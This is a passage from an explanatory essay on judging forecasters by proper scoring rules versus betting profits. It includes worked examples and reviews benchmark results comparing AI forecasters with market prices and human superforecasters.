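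In a real market, a large order uses up the cheapest offers and has to continue at worse prices. The extra cost, compared with buying everything at the first price, is the liquidity loss. The full result is

expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss

where the score gap is the challenger's expected score minus the incumbent's. If the divergence is at least as large as the liquidity loss, a challenger with a better expected score is certain to have a positive expected profit. In the running example, the 0.2 tickets can cost up to five cents more than the posted 60 cents on average before the liquidity loss exceeds the divergence. That limit is 65 cents, the price at which a bet on the event becomes a bet on the Brier score.

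### Why other bets can fail

Gu and colleagues call a betting strategy robustly profitable if it has a positive expected profit whenever the forecaster's expected score is at least as good as the price's, whatever the true probabilities are. They prove that for each proper score, every robustly profitable strategy is essentially the one in the table, except that the trader can multiply all its bets by a positive number and can add the same number of tickets on every outcome, because a full set costs one dollar and pays one dollar. The theorem compares strategies only as the forecast approaches the price. At larger distances, the divergence leaves a margin of expected profit, so a slightly different bet can still be robustly profitable.

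The proof uses the fact that the divergence shrinks much faster than the profit as the two forecasts get closer. When the forecasts are very close, the challenger therefore has the better score in nearly the same cases in which the matching bet makes money. With a bet in any other direction, the better forecaster loses money for some true probabilities at which the matching bet wins.

For a single yes-or-no question, this is a weak restriction, because a challenger with a better expected score under any proper rule always bets on the right side. Over many questions, though, the size of each bet matters. Suppose the incumbent always forecasts 50%. On one question in ten, the challenger correctly forecasts 90%. On the others, it forecasts 55% when the true probability is 45%. Its average Brier score is better by about 0.009, but if it buys one ticket per question, it loses half a cent per question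 on average, because its small errors are so common that they outweigh its large successes. With the Brier bet, it buys 0.8 tickets on each question of the first kind and 0.1 on each of the second, and makes an average of 2.75 cents per question.

### Accurate forecasters that lose money

With three or more outcomes, a forecaster with a better score than the price can lose money even on a single question. In the first example from Gu and colleagues, a forecaster beats the price on the Brier score but loses money by Kelly betting.

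| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Price | 80 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Tickets from one dollar, Kelly | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Tickets, Brier bet | −0.32 | +0.44 | −0.12 |

The squared distance to the true probabilities is 0.918 for the forecast and 0.980 for the price, so the forecast has the better Brier score. The Kelly bettor's tickets cost one dollar but are worth 72 cents on average. The Brier bet has an expected profit of 14 cents, of which 6.2 cents come from the score gap and 7.8 cents from the divergence.

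Gu and colleagues attribute the loss to Kelly betting treating the forecast as the truth. But the log score also predicts the loss. The forecast's expected log score is −2.73, worse than the price's −2.09, because the forecast gave only 4% to the most common outcome. The log bet from the first table would lose about 49 cents. The two scores rank the predictors differently, and each bet gains or loses money in line with its own score's ranking.

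Kelly betting is robustly profitable for the log score. If the forecaster beats the price on that score, the expected logarithm of its wealth rises, and so does its expected wealth. When the forecast is close to the price, the Kelly bet is nearly the same as the log bet plus one ticket on every outcome. An organisation that chooses predictors by Brier score and tests them with Kelly bets is therefore using two different standards. With three or more outcomes, these standards can conflict however close the forecasts are, because the Brier and log bets generally still point in different directions.

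In another example, the trader bets only on the outcome where its forecast differs most from the price. The prices are 10, 89 and 1 cents, the forecasts are 61%, 39% and 0%, and the true probabilities are 5%, 10% and 85%. The forecast has a better Brier score than the price. It differs most from the price on the first outcome, by 51 points, so the trader pays 10 cents for a ticket worth 5. It differs by 50 points on the second outcome, where selling a ticket would have made 79 cents on average.

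### An inaccurate forecaster that profits

A challenger can also make a profit with a worse forecast than the market's, even on a yes-or-no question. Suppose the price is 50 cents, the true probability is 60% and the challenger forecasts 90%. The challenger buys a ticket and makes an average of 10 cents, although its forecast is off by 30 percentage points and the price by only 10. Hubáček and Šír (2020) had already used the same numbers in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*.

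In the decomposition, the Brier bet of 0.8 tickets has a score gap of −0.08 and a divergence of 0.16, which add up to an expected profit of 8 cents. The challenger gains because its forecast is far from the price on the correct side. At a posted price, a ticket's true value doesn't depend on why the challenger bought it, and a forecast of 61% would have led it to buy the same single ticket.

Hubáček and Šír call this the market taker's advantage. The incumbent has to set a price, while the trader only has to decide whether that price is too high or too low. They consider a case in which the price, the forecast and the true probability are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Neither predictor has any information, and both are equally accurate on average. Yet the trader picks the right side two times out of three, because a random forecast is more likely to fall above a price that is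 too low than below it. With one ticket per question, the average profit is about 17 cents. If the predictors swap roles, the other one makes the same profit.

The advantage is greatest when the trader's errors are the opposite of the incumbent's. Suppose the true probability is always 60%, and the incumbent says 50% on half the questions and 70% on the rest. A challenger that says 90% when the incumbent says 50%, and 30% when the incumbent says 70%, always bets on the right side. With one ticket per question, it makes an average of 10 cents per question, exactly as much as a forecaster that knew the true probability. Hubáček and Šír prove a general version of this, and propose training models to make errors unlike the market's, even if that makes the models less accurate. This is sensible for a bettor, but if an organisation adopted predictors for their profits, developers would have a reason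 to build challengers that disagree with the incumbent more than the evidence justifies.

Profits in sports betting can come from sources even less related to forecasting. According to *Not feeling the buzz* (2023), a re-examination of research on online sportsbooks, many studies judge forecasting models by simulated returns against bookmakers' odds. The average odds across many bookmakers are already a good forecast, so a bettor can profit just by accepting any bookmaker's odds that are unusually generous compared with that average. Errors in the recorded odds can also produce simulated profits that no bettor could have made.

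### What goes wrong in a betting gate

A betting gate can favor the 90% forecaster over the better 50% forecaster whichever one is the incumbent. If the 90% forecaster is the challenger, a gate that adopts any challenger able to profit from the incumbent will replace the 50% forecast with the 90% one. If the 90% forecaster is the incumbent, a gate that rejects any challenger the incumbent can profit from will block the 50% forecaster, because buying at 50 cents gives the incumbent an expected profit of 10 cents.

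Using the first gate repeatedly can make predictions steadily worse. In the table, the true probability is 60% throughout, and each challenger has a positive expected profit against the predictor it replaces.

| Incumbent | Challenger | Challenger's bet | Expected profit | Error after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | buys at 50 cents | 10 cents | 15 points |
| 75% | 40% | sells at 75 cents | 15 cents | 20 points |
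| 40% | 85% | buys at 40 cents | 20 cents | 25 points |
| 85% | 30% | sells at 85 cents | 25 cents | 30 points |

The profits grow because each new incumbent is easier to beat than the last. Bio-creep in diagnostic software required a gate that tolerated small losses, but here the decline occurs even though every challenger has to win. A gate that compared expected Brier scores would reject all four challengers, given enough data.

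Requiring that the challenger profit and the incumbent not profit prevents this decline but blocks good challengers. If the true probability is 60% and the incumbent predicts 50%, a challenger that predicts 61% fails, because the incumbent can sell it a $1 contract for 61 cents and expect to make one cent. To pass, the challenger would have to be exactly right or err toward the incumbent's prediction.

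A gap between the buying and selling prices doesn't solve the problem either. Gu and colleagues extend their bets to markets with such a gap, where the trader buys only if its forecast is above the buying price and sells only if it is below the selling price. Suppose an incumbent that forecasts 50% sells tickets at 60 cents and buys them at 40. The 90% forecaster would then make no profit if the true probability were 60%. But if it were 65%, a challenger that forecasts 99% would still make five cents per ticket, with an error of 34 points against the incumbent's 15. With this gap, a challenger that trades in the right direction profits whenever the incumbent's error exceeds 10 points, however large the challenger's own error is.

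A forecaster with a worse score can still profit, because a trade at a posted price tests the forecast only at that price. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) shows that every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted combination of simple scores. Each simple score has a threshold θ and measures the result of buying a ticket at price θ whenever the forecast is above θ. Forecasts of 50% and 90% lead to different decisions only for thresholds between the two. If the true probability is 60%, the 90% forecaster gains on average by buying at prices from 50 to 60 cents and loses at prices from 60 to 90. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so the losses outweigh the gains. The log score gives threshold θ a weight of 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so thresholds near 0 and 1 count more. A bet at the incumbent's price uses only the 50-cent threshold, where the 90% forecaster's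 advantage over the 50% forecaster is largest.

It also follows that the choice of score doesn't matter if the challenger meets a strict condition. If it does at least as well as the incumbent at every threshold, it does at least as well under every proper score. Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting the average score against the threshold in a Murphy diagram, and show that an evaluator needs to check only a finite number of thresholds. They also cite a theorem that a forecaster who makes ideal use of its information does at least as well as any forecaster who has only that information or less. A challenger that sees the incumbent's forecast and makes ideal use of it therefore cannot do worse under any proper score. A profit would be good evidence for such a challenger, but the organisation would first have to know that the challenger was ideal.

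Paleka and colleagues recommend first reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration. If a system does better on all three, they recommend then using a measure such as market profit to show the size of its advantage. Under this procedure, a profit cannot make up for a worse score.

### Using a profit without replacing the predictor

If a challenger's expected profit is positive at the posted price of a yes-or-no question, the true probability is on the challenger's side of that price. This shows that the organisation should move its forecast in that direction, but not how far.

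With the Brier bet, the record also shows how far to go. Let π be the challenger's average profit per question from buying 2(q − p) tickets at the incumbent's price, and D the average squared difference between the two forecasts. If the organisation moves its forecast a fraction t of the way from the incumbent's to the challenger's, its average Brier score improves by

t · π − t² · D

If the profit π is positive, a small enough step is therefore an improvement. The best step is t = π/(2D). Moving all the way, which replaces the incumbent, helps only if π is greater than D.

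For the challenger that forecasts 90% when the incumbent forecasts 50%, and 30% when the incumbent forecasts 70%, π is 0.08 and D is 0.16. The best step is a quarter of the way from the incumbent's forecast to the challenger's, which gives the true probability, 60%, in both cases. Replacing the incumbent would have made the average Brier score worse by 0.08. In the running example, π is 0.02 and D is 0.01, so the best step is all the way. These figures are long-run averages. An organisation that estimates the best step from a short record should test the new forecast on fresh questions, because the estimate will partly reflect chance.

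The decomposition holds for each outcome separately, so it holds exactly for the realised profits and scores in any record. An organisation that has kept only the profits from these bets can recover the score comparison by subtracting the divergence, which it can calculate before any question resolves. Suppose the 90% forecaster makes 100 Brier bets at 50 cents and the event happens 60 times. It earns $8, but the divergence adds up to 16, so its total Brier score is 8 worse than that of a 50% forecast. Requiring the profit to exceed the total divergence is therefore the same as using a score gate with no margin.

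If the challenger is better on only one subject, the organisation can use it just for that subject. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022) describes a system in which anyone can submit a group of cases together with a model that does better on them. If the submission passes, the system uses the new model for that group and keeps the old one everywhere else. Each accepted submission lowers the overall loss by at least ε/2, where ε is a chosen target, and at most 2/ε submissions can be accepted. If ε is 0.02, each accepted submission lowers the loss by at least 0.01, and there can be at most 100 of them.

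Groups can overlap, so a later change may undo an earlier improvement. *Diversified Ensembling* (2024), which reports an experiment with this method, describes a repair in which the system records which earlier version did best on each group and returns to that version for the group if a change increases the group's error. These systems accept submissions for reducing the error on a group, not for making money. An organisation could use betting profits to find promising groups, but it should compare scores within those groups before making a change.

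### Making the price move

The 90% forecaster profits because every ticket costs 50 cents, no matter how many it buys. In Hanson's market with the log score and b set to one dollar, the price rises with each purchase, and buying about 2.2 tickets moves it from 50 to 90 cents.

| | Posted price of 50 cents | Log market |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 2.2 tickets | $1.10 | $1.61 |
| Average price per ticket | 50 cents | 73 cents |
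| Expected payout at a true probability of 60% | $1.32 | $1.32 |
| Expected profit | +$0.22 | −$0.29 |

The liquidity loss is 51 cents, equal to the divergence between the two forecasts under the log score. Gu and colleagues prove that these two amounts cancel in every automated market of this type if the trader moves the price all the way to its forecast, so only the score gap remains. Here that gap is −0.29 nats. The same forecaster would lose 0.08 in a market that used the Brier score.

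Full Kelly betting at a posted price also detects the error, because the growth rate of the bettor's money depends on the log score. The 90% forecaster turns one dollar into an average of $1.16 on a single question, but over many questions it typically loses about a quarter of its money per question.

In the log market, the protection depends on the trader moving the price all the way to its forecast. The 90% forecaster would gain about two cents by buying until the price reached 60 cents, and would still make a small profit if it stopped anywhere below about 69.5 cents, because only the later tickets lose money. A challenger that trades cautiously can make a steady profit even while its own forecasts remain worse than the incumbent's. Its profit then measures the quality of the prices it leaves behind, so the organisation should adopt those prices. If the organisation wants to adopt the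 challenger's own forecasts, it has to make the trades itself and move the price all the way to each forecast.

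## AI forecasters judged by score and by market profit

Prediction markets offer a practical test of these rules. The market price is the incumbent, because anyone can use it for free, and a language model is the challenger. Researchers have recorded many thousands of AI forecasts, along with the market prices at the time and the outcomes, so they can check whether models that score better than the price also make money trading against it.

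### Three measures for the same forecasts

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on questions from the prediction market Kalshi. An event such as a basketball championship contains several yes-or-no markets, one for each team. The published results cover 72,136 markets across 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. About three quarters of the events were in sports. Each of 23 models gave a probability for every market after receiving the same search results and the current market prices, so the challengers could see the incumbent's forecast.

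The first measure is the Brier score, averaged over the markets in each event and then over events. The second is calibration error. The evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0% to 10%, and compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of those events that happened. The calibration error is the average gap, with bins that hold more forecasts counting for more.

The third measure, market return, comes from spending one dollar on every market. The model buys "yes" tickets if its probability of yes, divided by the price of yes, is at least as high as the same ratio for no. Otherwise it buys "no" tickets. The return includes the original dollar, so breaking even means a return of 1. In the running example, the return would average 1.17.

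The table shows the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight, with 95% intervals.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Payout per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 ± 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.943 ± 0.042 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 ± 0.005 | 0.043 | 0.864 ± 0.052 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 ± 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.909 ± 0.101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 ± 0.007 | 0.067 | 0.883 ± 0.053 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 ± 0.008 | 0.060 | 0.805 ± 0.040 |
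| Market price | 0.187 ± 0.006 | 0.069 | 0.899 ± 0.043 |

Which models would replace the market depends on the measure. All five are better calibrated than the market price, including Llama 4 Scout, whose Brier score is much worse than the market's. Only GPT-5 has a better Brier score than the market, and its lead of 0.003 is well within the margin of error. All five have negative returns.

The models' ranking also depends on the measure. Claude Sonnet 4 is third on the Brier score, first on calibration and second on return, but its return could plausibly be between 0.81 and 1.01. That range includes break-even and the estimates for three of the other four models. Returns vary so much because a dollar spent on 5-cent tickets pays back either 20 dollars or nothing.

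Yang and colleagues write of "promising market returns", while Gu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Prophet Arena, later remarked that every agent on such leaderboards loses money. Both statements refer to the same figures. GPT-5's return of 0.943 is the best in the table, and it is a loss of 5.7 cents per dollar. It looks promising only compared with the market's 0.899, which is an odd standard. A forecaster that agrees with the price has no reason to prefer either side, and the rule settles ties by buying yes. Taken literally, the rule makes the market's figure the return from buying yes every time, which is little evidence of how accurate the price is.

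Several models had better Brier scores than the market when they forecast far in advance, but the market price reflected late news faster and became more accurate than the models as the resolution approached. Yang and colleagues excluded forecasts from the last three hours for this reason. An organisation might reasonably use a model for distant events and the market price for imminent ones.

### Returns with better stakes

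Under Prophet Arena's rule, the stake is one dollar whether the model disagrees with the price by one point or by forty. In July 2026, Gu and colleagues tested whether other stakes would make AI forecasts profitable. They used 94,453 forecasts by 18 models, each of which had forecast at least 600 resolved events on Kalshi and Polymarket. They simulated bets at the recorded buying and selling prices and assumed the bets would not move those prices.

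The table shows selected top performers using the Brier bet, which has larger stakes for larger disagreements. The return is the sum of two parts, one from the difference in scores and one from the divergence between forecast and price. The letters B and C mark different prompts for the same model.

| Model | Events | Brier lead over the price | Return from score | Return from divergence | Total return (95% interval) |
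|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | 1,113 | +0.0076 | +11.7% | +27.2% | +38.9% (27.4 to 50.9) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,140 | +0.0039 | +12.3% | +16.7% | +29.0% (16.7 to 42.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 866 | +0.0033 | +10.9% | +15.9% | +26.7% (14.4 to 41.4) |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | 842 | −0.0059 | −15.4% | +32.2% | +16.8% (2.3 to 33.3) |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | 979 | −0.0056 | −15.6% | +22.9% | +7.3% (−3.3 to 17.3) |

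The first three models made money and had better Brier scores than the market price, though the intervals for their margins just exclude zero. GPT-5.5 with prompt B made money with a worse score than the price. If the organisation had used a gate based only on profit, it would have adopted this model and made its forecasts slightly less accurate. These are the best results from a group of 18 models, most of which lost money.

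Other ways of sizing the bets did much worse with the same forecasts. Concentrating the money on the largest disagreements would have returned between 2% and 9% for the top three models. Favouring small disagreements would have lost up to 5%. Full Kelly bets lost nearly everything for four of the five models in the table. For the fifth, GPT-5.6 Sol, they showed a huge profit, but the interval was so wide that the profit is meaningless.

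Forecasters with the same score and the same betting rule can still make different profits. Gu and colleagues created four artificial forecasters on 27,516 real markets, each scoring 0.05 worse than the market price on the quadratic score. With Brier bets, the forecasters lost between 30% and 77% of the money staked, depending on how often and how successfully they departed from the price.

Gu and colleagues, one of whom works for Kalshi's research arm, also tried the method with real money. An agent based on Gemini 3 traded on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026, starting with $200. It issued 1,605 forecasts and placed 396 orders, of which 236 went through, in 129 markets. It finished with $360.67, a return of 80.33%, after paying $26.31 in fees, about 13% of its starting capital.

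Without the three best and three worst trades, the return falls to 24.2%, so a few trades produced most of the profit. The agent also adjusted its positions as prices moved, so it could profit by predicting the next price as well as the final outcome. Gu and colleagues present the pilot as a test of whether the strategy can remain profitable despite fees, spreads and thin markets. The strategy passed that test, but the pilot is weak evidence about Gemini 3's accuracy.

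### The same forecasts under five trading rules

A model can also become better at predicting and worse at trading. *The losing winner* (2025), by Jang, Kim and Zhang, describes an agent that was trained by reinforcement learning to predict outcomes correctly and traded by a fixed rule. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), by Wang, Wang and colleagues, reports that the agent's most accurate version returned −14.8%. Simple accuracy doesn't take price into account. A trader who buys 90-cent tickets that pay $1 on events that happen 88% of the time is right 88% of the time but loses two cents per ticket on average.

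Wang and colleagues separated forecasting skill from trading skill by keeping the forecasts fixed and changing only the trading rule. They replayed 58 trades that their agent, Raven, had considered on Polymarket. The first rule in the table puts $10 on every forecast with a positive edge, meaning a probability above the price. The full filter rejects trades that rely on old data, have low confidence, are in thin markets, or would put too much money on one event.

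| Trading rule | Trades | Return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every positive edge | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| Stakes proportional to the edge | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 on edges above 5 points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| Full filter, $10 each | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
| Full filter, a quarter of the Kelly stake | 42 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

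The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored. Yet the last rule made a profit with them. Staking more on larger disagreements lost heavily because the largest disagreements were mostly the model's mistakes. A similar rule had worked best for Gu and colleagues. The Brier bet's guarantee holds only if the forecaster beats the price.

The profit is also uncertain. Some of the positions were still open, so Wang and colleagues valued them at market prices. When they added 90 trades from an earlier version of the agent and used $10 stakes throughout, the return was 5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to 16.1%. The experiment is more convincing as evidence about profit as a measure, because the same set of forecasts produced returns from −55.5% to +15.9%.

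The trading venue can make a similar difference. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites a 57-day trial called Prediction Arena, in which six leading language models traded with real money and made all their own decisions. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi, while the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%. An organisation comparing forecasters by profit should therefore apply the same staking rule to all of them, at the same prices and times.

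### Subtracting the market's score

A benchmark could instead report how far each model beats the price on a proper score. It might seem that this would reward models for knowing something the market doesn't, and penalise those that merely copy it. But if all the models answer the same questions, it cannot change their order. Let Bₖ be model k's average Brier score and M the market's average on the same questions. The model's lead is

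M − Bₖ

M is the same for every model, so the model with the lowest Brier score also has the largest lead.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, published by Vaticinus Research in June 2026, confirmed this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Vaticinus builds forecasting systems, so it has a commercial interest in how they are evaluated. In the July 2024 round, the market's Brier score was 0.069, better than all 130 model configurations. The best configuration, a version of GPT-4o, scored 0.100. Its prompt included the market price, as did the prompts of 14 of the top 15. Subtracting the market's score from each model's score would only have ranked the models by how far they fell short of the market.

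If the models answer different questions, the market's score, M, differs between them, so subtracting it can change their ranking. This partly corrects for some models having had easier questions. The subtraction also sets a zero point, at which a model scores the same as the market. An organisation can ignore M when choosing among challengers that answered the same questions, but it needs M to decide whether the best of them should replace the market price.

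### What a forecast adds to the price

To measure new information, Vaticinus Research first predicts the outcomes from the market price alone, using a logistic regression. It then adds the model's forecast as a second input and measures how much better the regression fits:

gain = (1/n) · [log-likelihood with price and forecast − log-likelihood with price alone]

The result is in nats per question. A model that copies the price gains nothing, however good its Brier score, but one that is less accurate than the price can have a positive gain if its forecasts contain information the price doesn't reflect.

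Adding any second input improves the fit slightly, even if the input is pure noise. With n questions, the expected improvement from noise is 1/(2n), or 0.002 nats for 250 questions and 0.018 for 28. After Vaticinus Research subtracted this amount, the average gain from language models was only 0.0012 nats across 370,972 forecasts made between July 2024 and May 2026. Newer models did no better than older ones.

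In the one round for which their forecasts are public, human superforecasters did better, with an average gain of 0.091 nats after the same correction. On the 56 questions that both groups answered, the humans gained 0.084 nats and the models lost 0.003. The interval for that difference runs from 0.004 to 0.177, so it is reasonably clear that the humans did better, but not by how much. The humans may also have gained by correcting a known bias in market prices, which would require no private information.

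The finding about language models applies to those that forecast from a prompt. Systems from outside teams, which often do their own research, gained 0.0040 nats on average, though nearly all of this gain disappears when the best round is left out. The finding also doesn't rule out the small Brier leads that Gu and colleagues found. Those leads came from newer models on a different mix of questions, and from the best performers among 18.

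This measure is unsuitable as a gate. When Vaticinus Research split the questions in half and ranked the models by it on each half, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.09, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score. The measure also tests whether a forecast adds information to the existing one, rather than whether it would be a good replacement. In the running example, the incumbent always forecasts 60%, and the first regression can use the outcomes to correct this to 70%. The challenger's forecast then adds nothing, although the organisation should clearly adopt the challenger. An overconfident model can add information and still be a bad replacement, so a positive gain is a reason to combine a model with the price.

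### The score for copying the price

Each round of ForecastBench has 250 market questions, taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and 250 questions generated from data series such as economic statistics. The human forecasters and most AI entries could see a recent price for each market question.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting the market price unchanged. The benchmark reports results on an index where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. On 11 August 2026, copying the price scored 70.93 on market questions, and three quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price in their prompt and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it.

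Dominus then tested 527 entries individually against the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The standard was demanding because the scoring uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due. That price is ten days newer than the one in the prompt and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084.

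Two forecasters came close to beating the price. Cassi, a system from Cassi AI, had a Brier score 0.0220 better than the price (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403). The median superforecaster forecast was 0.0173 better (0.0016 to 0.0354). Neither result remains significant after the correction, but other people had singled out both forecasters before Dominus ran the tests, so luck is a less likely explanation than it would be for two names picked from a list of 527.

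### AI systems and superforecasters in 2026

The gap between AI systems and the best human forecasters has nearly closed this year. In early 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, found superforecasters ahead by 0.017 on ForecastBench's overall Brier score and projected parity for November. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity. A test of equal accuracy between the AI system Cassi and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. Cassi also became the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, where it led them 76.6 to 75.6 on 11 August.

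Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest too. It objects that the 2024 human forecasts are out of date and came from people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts in teams. It also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

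However, Cassi scores more than five points higher on market questions than copying the market price would, so copying doesn't explain its position. Its system does check its answers against the market price, which improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01. A better objection is that the human forecasts are old. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

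AI and human results are also close in contests against current human forecasts. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August and that AI agents held five of the top ten places (he works with a company that makes one). In the head-to-head contest that Wilson reported on 1 December, the AI team trailed the professionals by 0.26 points a question, compared with 20 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote on 19 November that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

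### How many questions each measure needs

With differences this small, the number of resolved questions largely determines what a gate can detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive the number for the Brier score. Let p and q be the two forecasts, f the true frequency and a the challenger's true lead. The variance of the difference between the scores on one question is 4f(1 − f)(q − p)². To have an 80% chance of confirming the lead, in a one-sided test with a 5% false positive rate, the evaluator needs about

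n = 6.18 · 4f(1 − f)(q − p)² / a²

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume that events happen half the time and that the forecasts are 15 points apart. Detecting a lead of 0.02 then takes 348 questions, and the number quadruples each time the lead halves, to 1,392 for 0.01 and 5,567 for 0.005. If the forecasts are closer together, the same lead takes fewer questions to detect because there is less noise. Claude Fable 5's lead of 0.0039 over the market would take about 1,300 questions, judging by the width of its interval, rather than the 9,000 that the 15-point assumption implies.

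The next table shows the same calculation for profits, in the running example and in a mixture where half the questions are long shots. On the long shots, the market price and the true frequency are both 5%, and the challenger forecasts 6%.

| Measure | Running example | Half long shots |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score lead | 520 | 1,070 |
| Log score lead | 540 | 1,250 |
| Profit from Brier bets | 130 | 270 |
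| Profit from one ticket per question | 130 | 320 |
| Profit from one dollar per question | 130 | 8,700 |

In the running example, a profit test needs only a quarter as many questions as a score test because, like the direct bet, it tests a weaker claim. Among the long shots, one dollar buys 20 tickets on a question where the challenger has no information, and the wins and losses on those tickets make the profit from the other half hard to detect. Brier bets put very little money on those questions, so they avoid most of the noise.

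Prophet Arena uses the one-dollar rule. If its events are independent, GPT-5's interval implies that confirming a true profit of 5 cents per dollar would take about 1,550 events, slightly more than the benchmark had. Confirming a profit of 2 cents would take about 9,700. Claude Sonnet 4's returns varied more, so confirming even a 5-cent profit would take about 9,000 events.

The number of questions needed to detect information beyond the price is roughly 3.1 divided by the gain per question in nats. Detecting the superforecasters' gain of 0.091 would take about 34 questions, while detecting the language models' gain of 0.0012 would take about 2,600. A ForecastBench round has 250 market questions, which explains why the rankings of individual models on this measure were almost random.

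Cassi's and the superforecasters' scores on market questions differ by only 0.0047, and the superforecasters' current score is based on 57 questions. Confirming that Cassi is better would take about 6,300 questions if both answered the same ones and their forecasts differed by 15 points, or about 1,600 if their forecasts differed by half as much.

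## Testing a predictor by arbitrage before any outcome is known

All the gates so far need resolved questions, often hundreds of them. An organisation that relies on forecasts about 2035 can't wait until then to choose a predictor, but it can check now whether a predictor's forecasts contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed such checks for AI models whose answers people can no longer judge. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turned them into a betting test, in which exploiting a predictor means making a guaranteed profit.

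### The largest guaranteed profit

Suppose a predictor gives 50% to an event and 60% to the event not happening. At fixed prices, an arbitrageur could repeatedly sell tickets on both outcomes for a guaranteed profit, so even a tiny contradiction would bring unlimited profit. To make the profit finite, Paleka and colleagues treat the forecasts as the opening prices of Hanson's logarithmic market maker, with the liquidity parameter b set to one dollar.

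If the arbitrageur moves the price on question i from the forecast Fᵢ to pᵢ, it gains ln(pᵢ/Fᵢ) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − Fᵢ)) if it doesn't. The arbitrage metric V is the largest total gain it can guarantee:

V = max (over new prices) of min (over possible outcomes) of Σᵢ gainᵢ

Only logically possible combinations of outcomes count, so an event and its negation can't both happen. For an event with forecast a and its negation with forecast c, the solution is

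V = −2 · ln( √(a(1 − c)) + √((1 − a)c) )

For 50% and 60%, V is −2 · ln(√0.20 + √0.30), or about 0.01. The arbitrageur sells about 0.2 tickets of each kind, which lowers the prices from 50 and 60 cents to 45 and 55. It receives an average of $1.05 per pair and pays out $1, so it keeps five cents per pair, or about one cent on 0.2 pairs. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if V is at least 0.01.

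V is much lower for smaller contradictions, such as 0.0001 for forecasts of 50% and 51%. It is higher for contradictions near certainty. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but their V is 0.057.

Profit in this market is a difference in log scores, so a V of 0.01 means that some other pair of forecasts would score at least 0.01 nats better in total than the predictor's, whatever happens. A set of forecasts is coherent if it fits some probability distribution. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves the general result that, for any incoherent set, some coherent set scores better in every outcome. No set scores better than a coherent one in every outcome, so V can't show which of two coherent predictors is better. In the running example, V is zero for both the incumbent and the challenger.

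### Ten checks and their relation to accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested whether forecasters that contradict themselves less are more accurate. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles, all of which resolved between May and August 2024. GPT-4o combined these into sets of logically related questions, with 500 sets for each of ten consistency checks. The forecasters were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview, which answered each question separately.

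The table gives the correlation between each forecaster's average V and its Brier score. A positive number means that forecasters with more contradictions were less accurate. F(Q if P) is the forecast for Q given that P happens.

| Check | Rule | Site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(P in other words) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
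| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) when P implies Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | F(P and Q) lies between F(P) + F(Q) − 1 and the smaller of F(P) and F(Q) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | F(P or Q) lies between the larger of F(P) and F(Q) and their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P and Q) + F(P or Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | F(P) · F(Q if P) = F(P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
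| Double conditional | F(P) · F(Q if P) · F(R if P and Q) = F(P, Q and R) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
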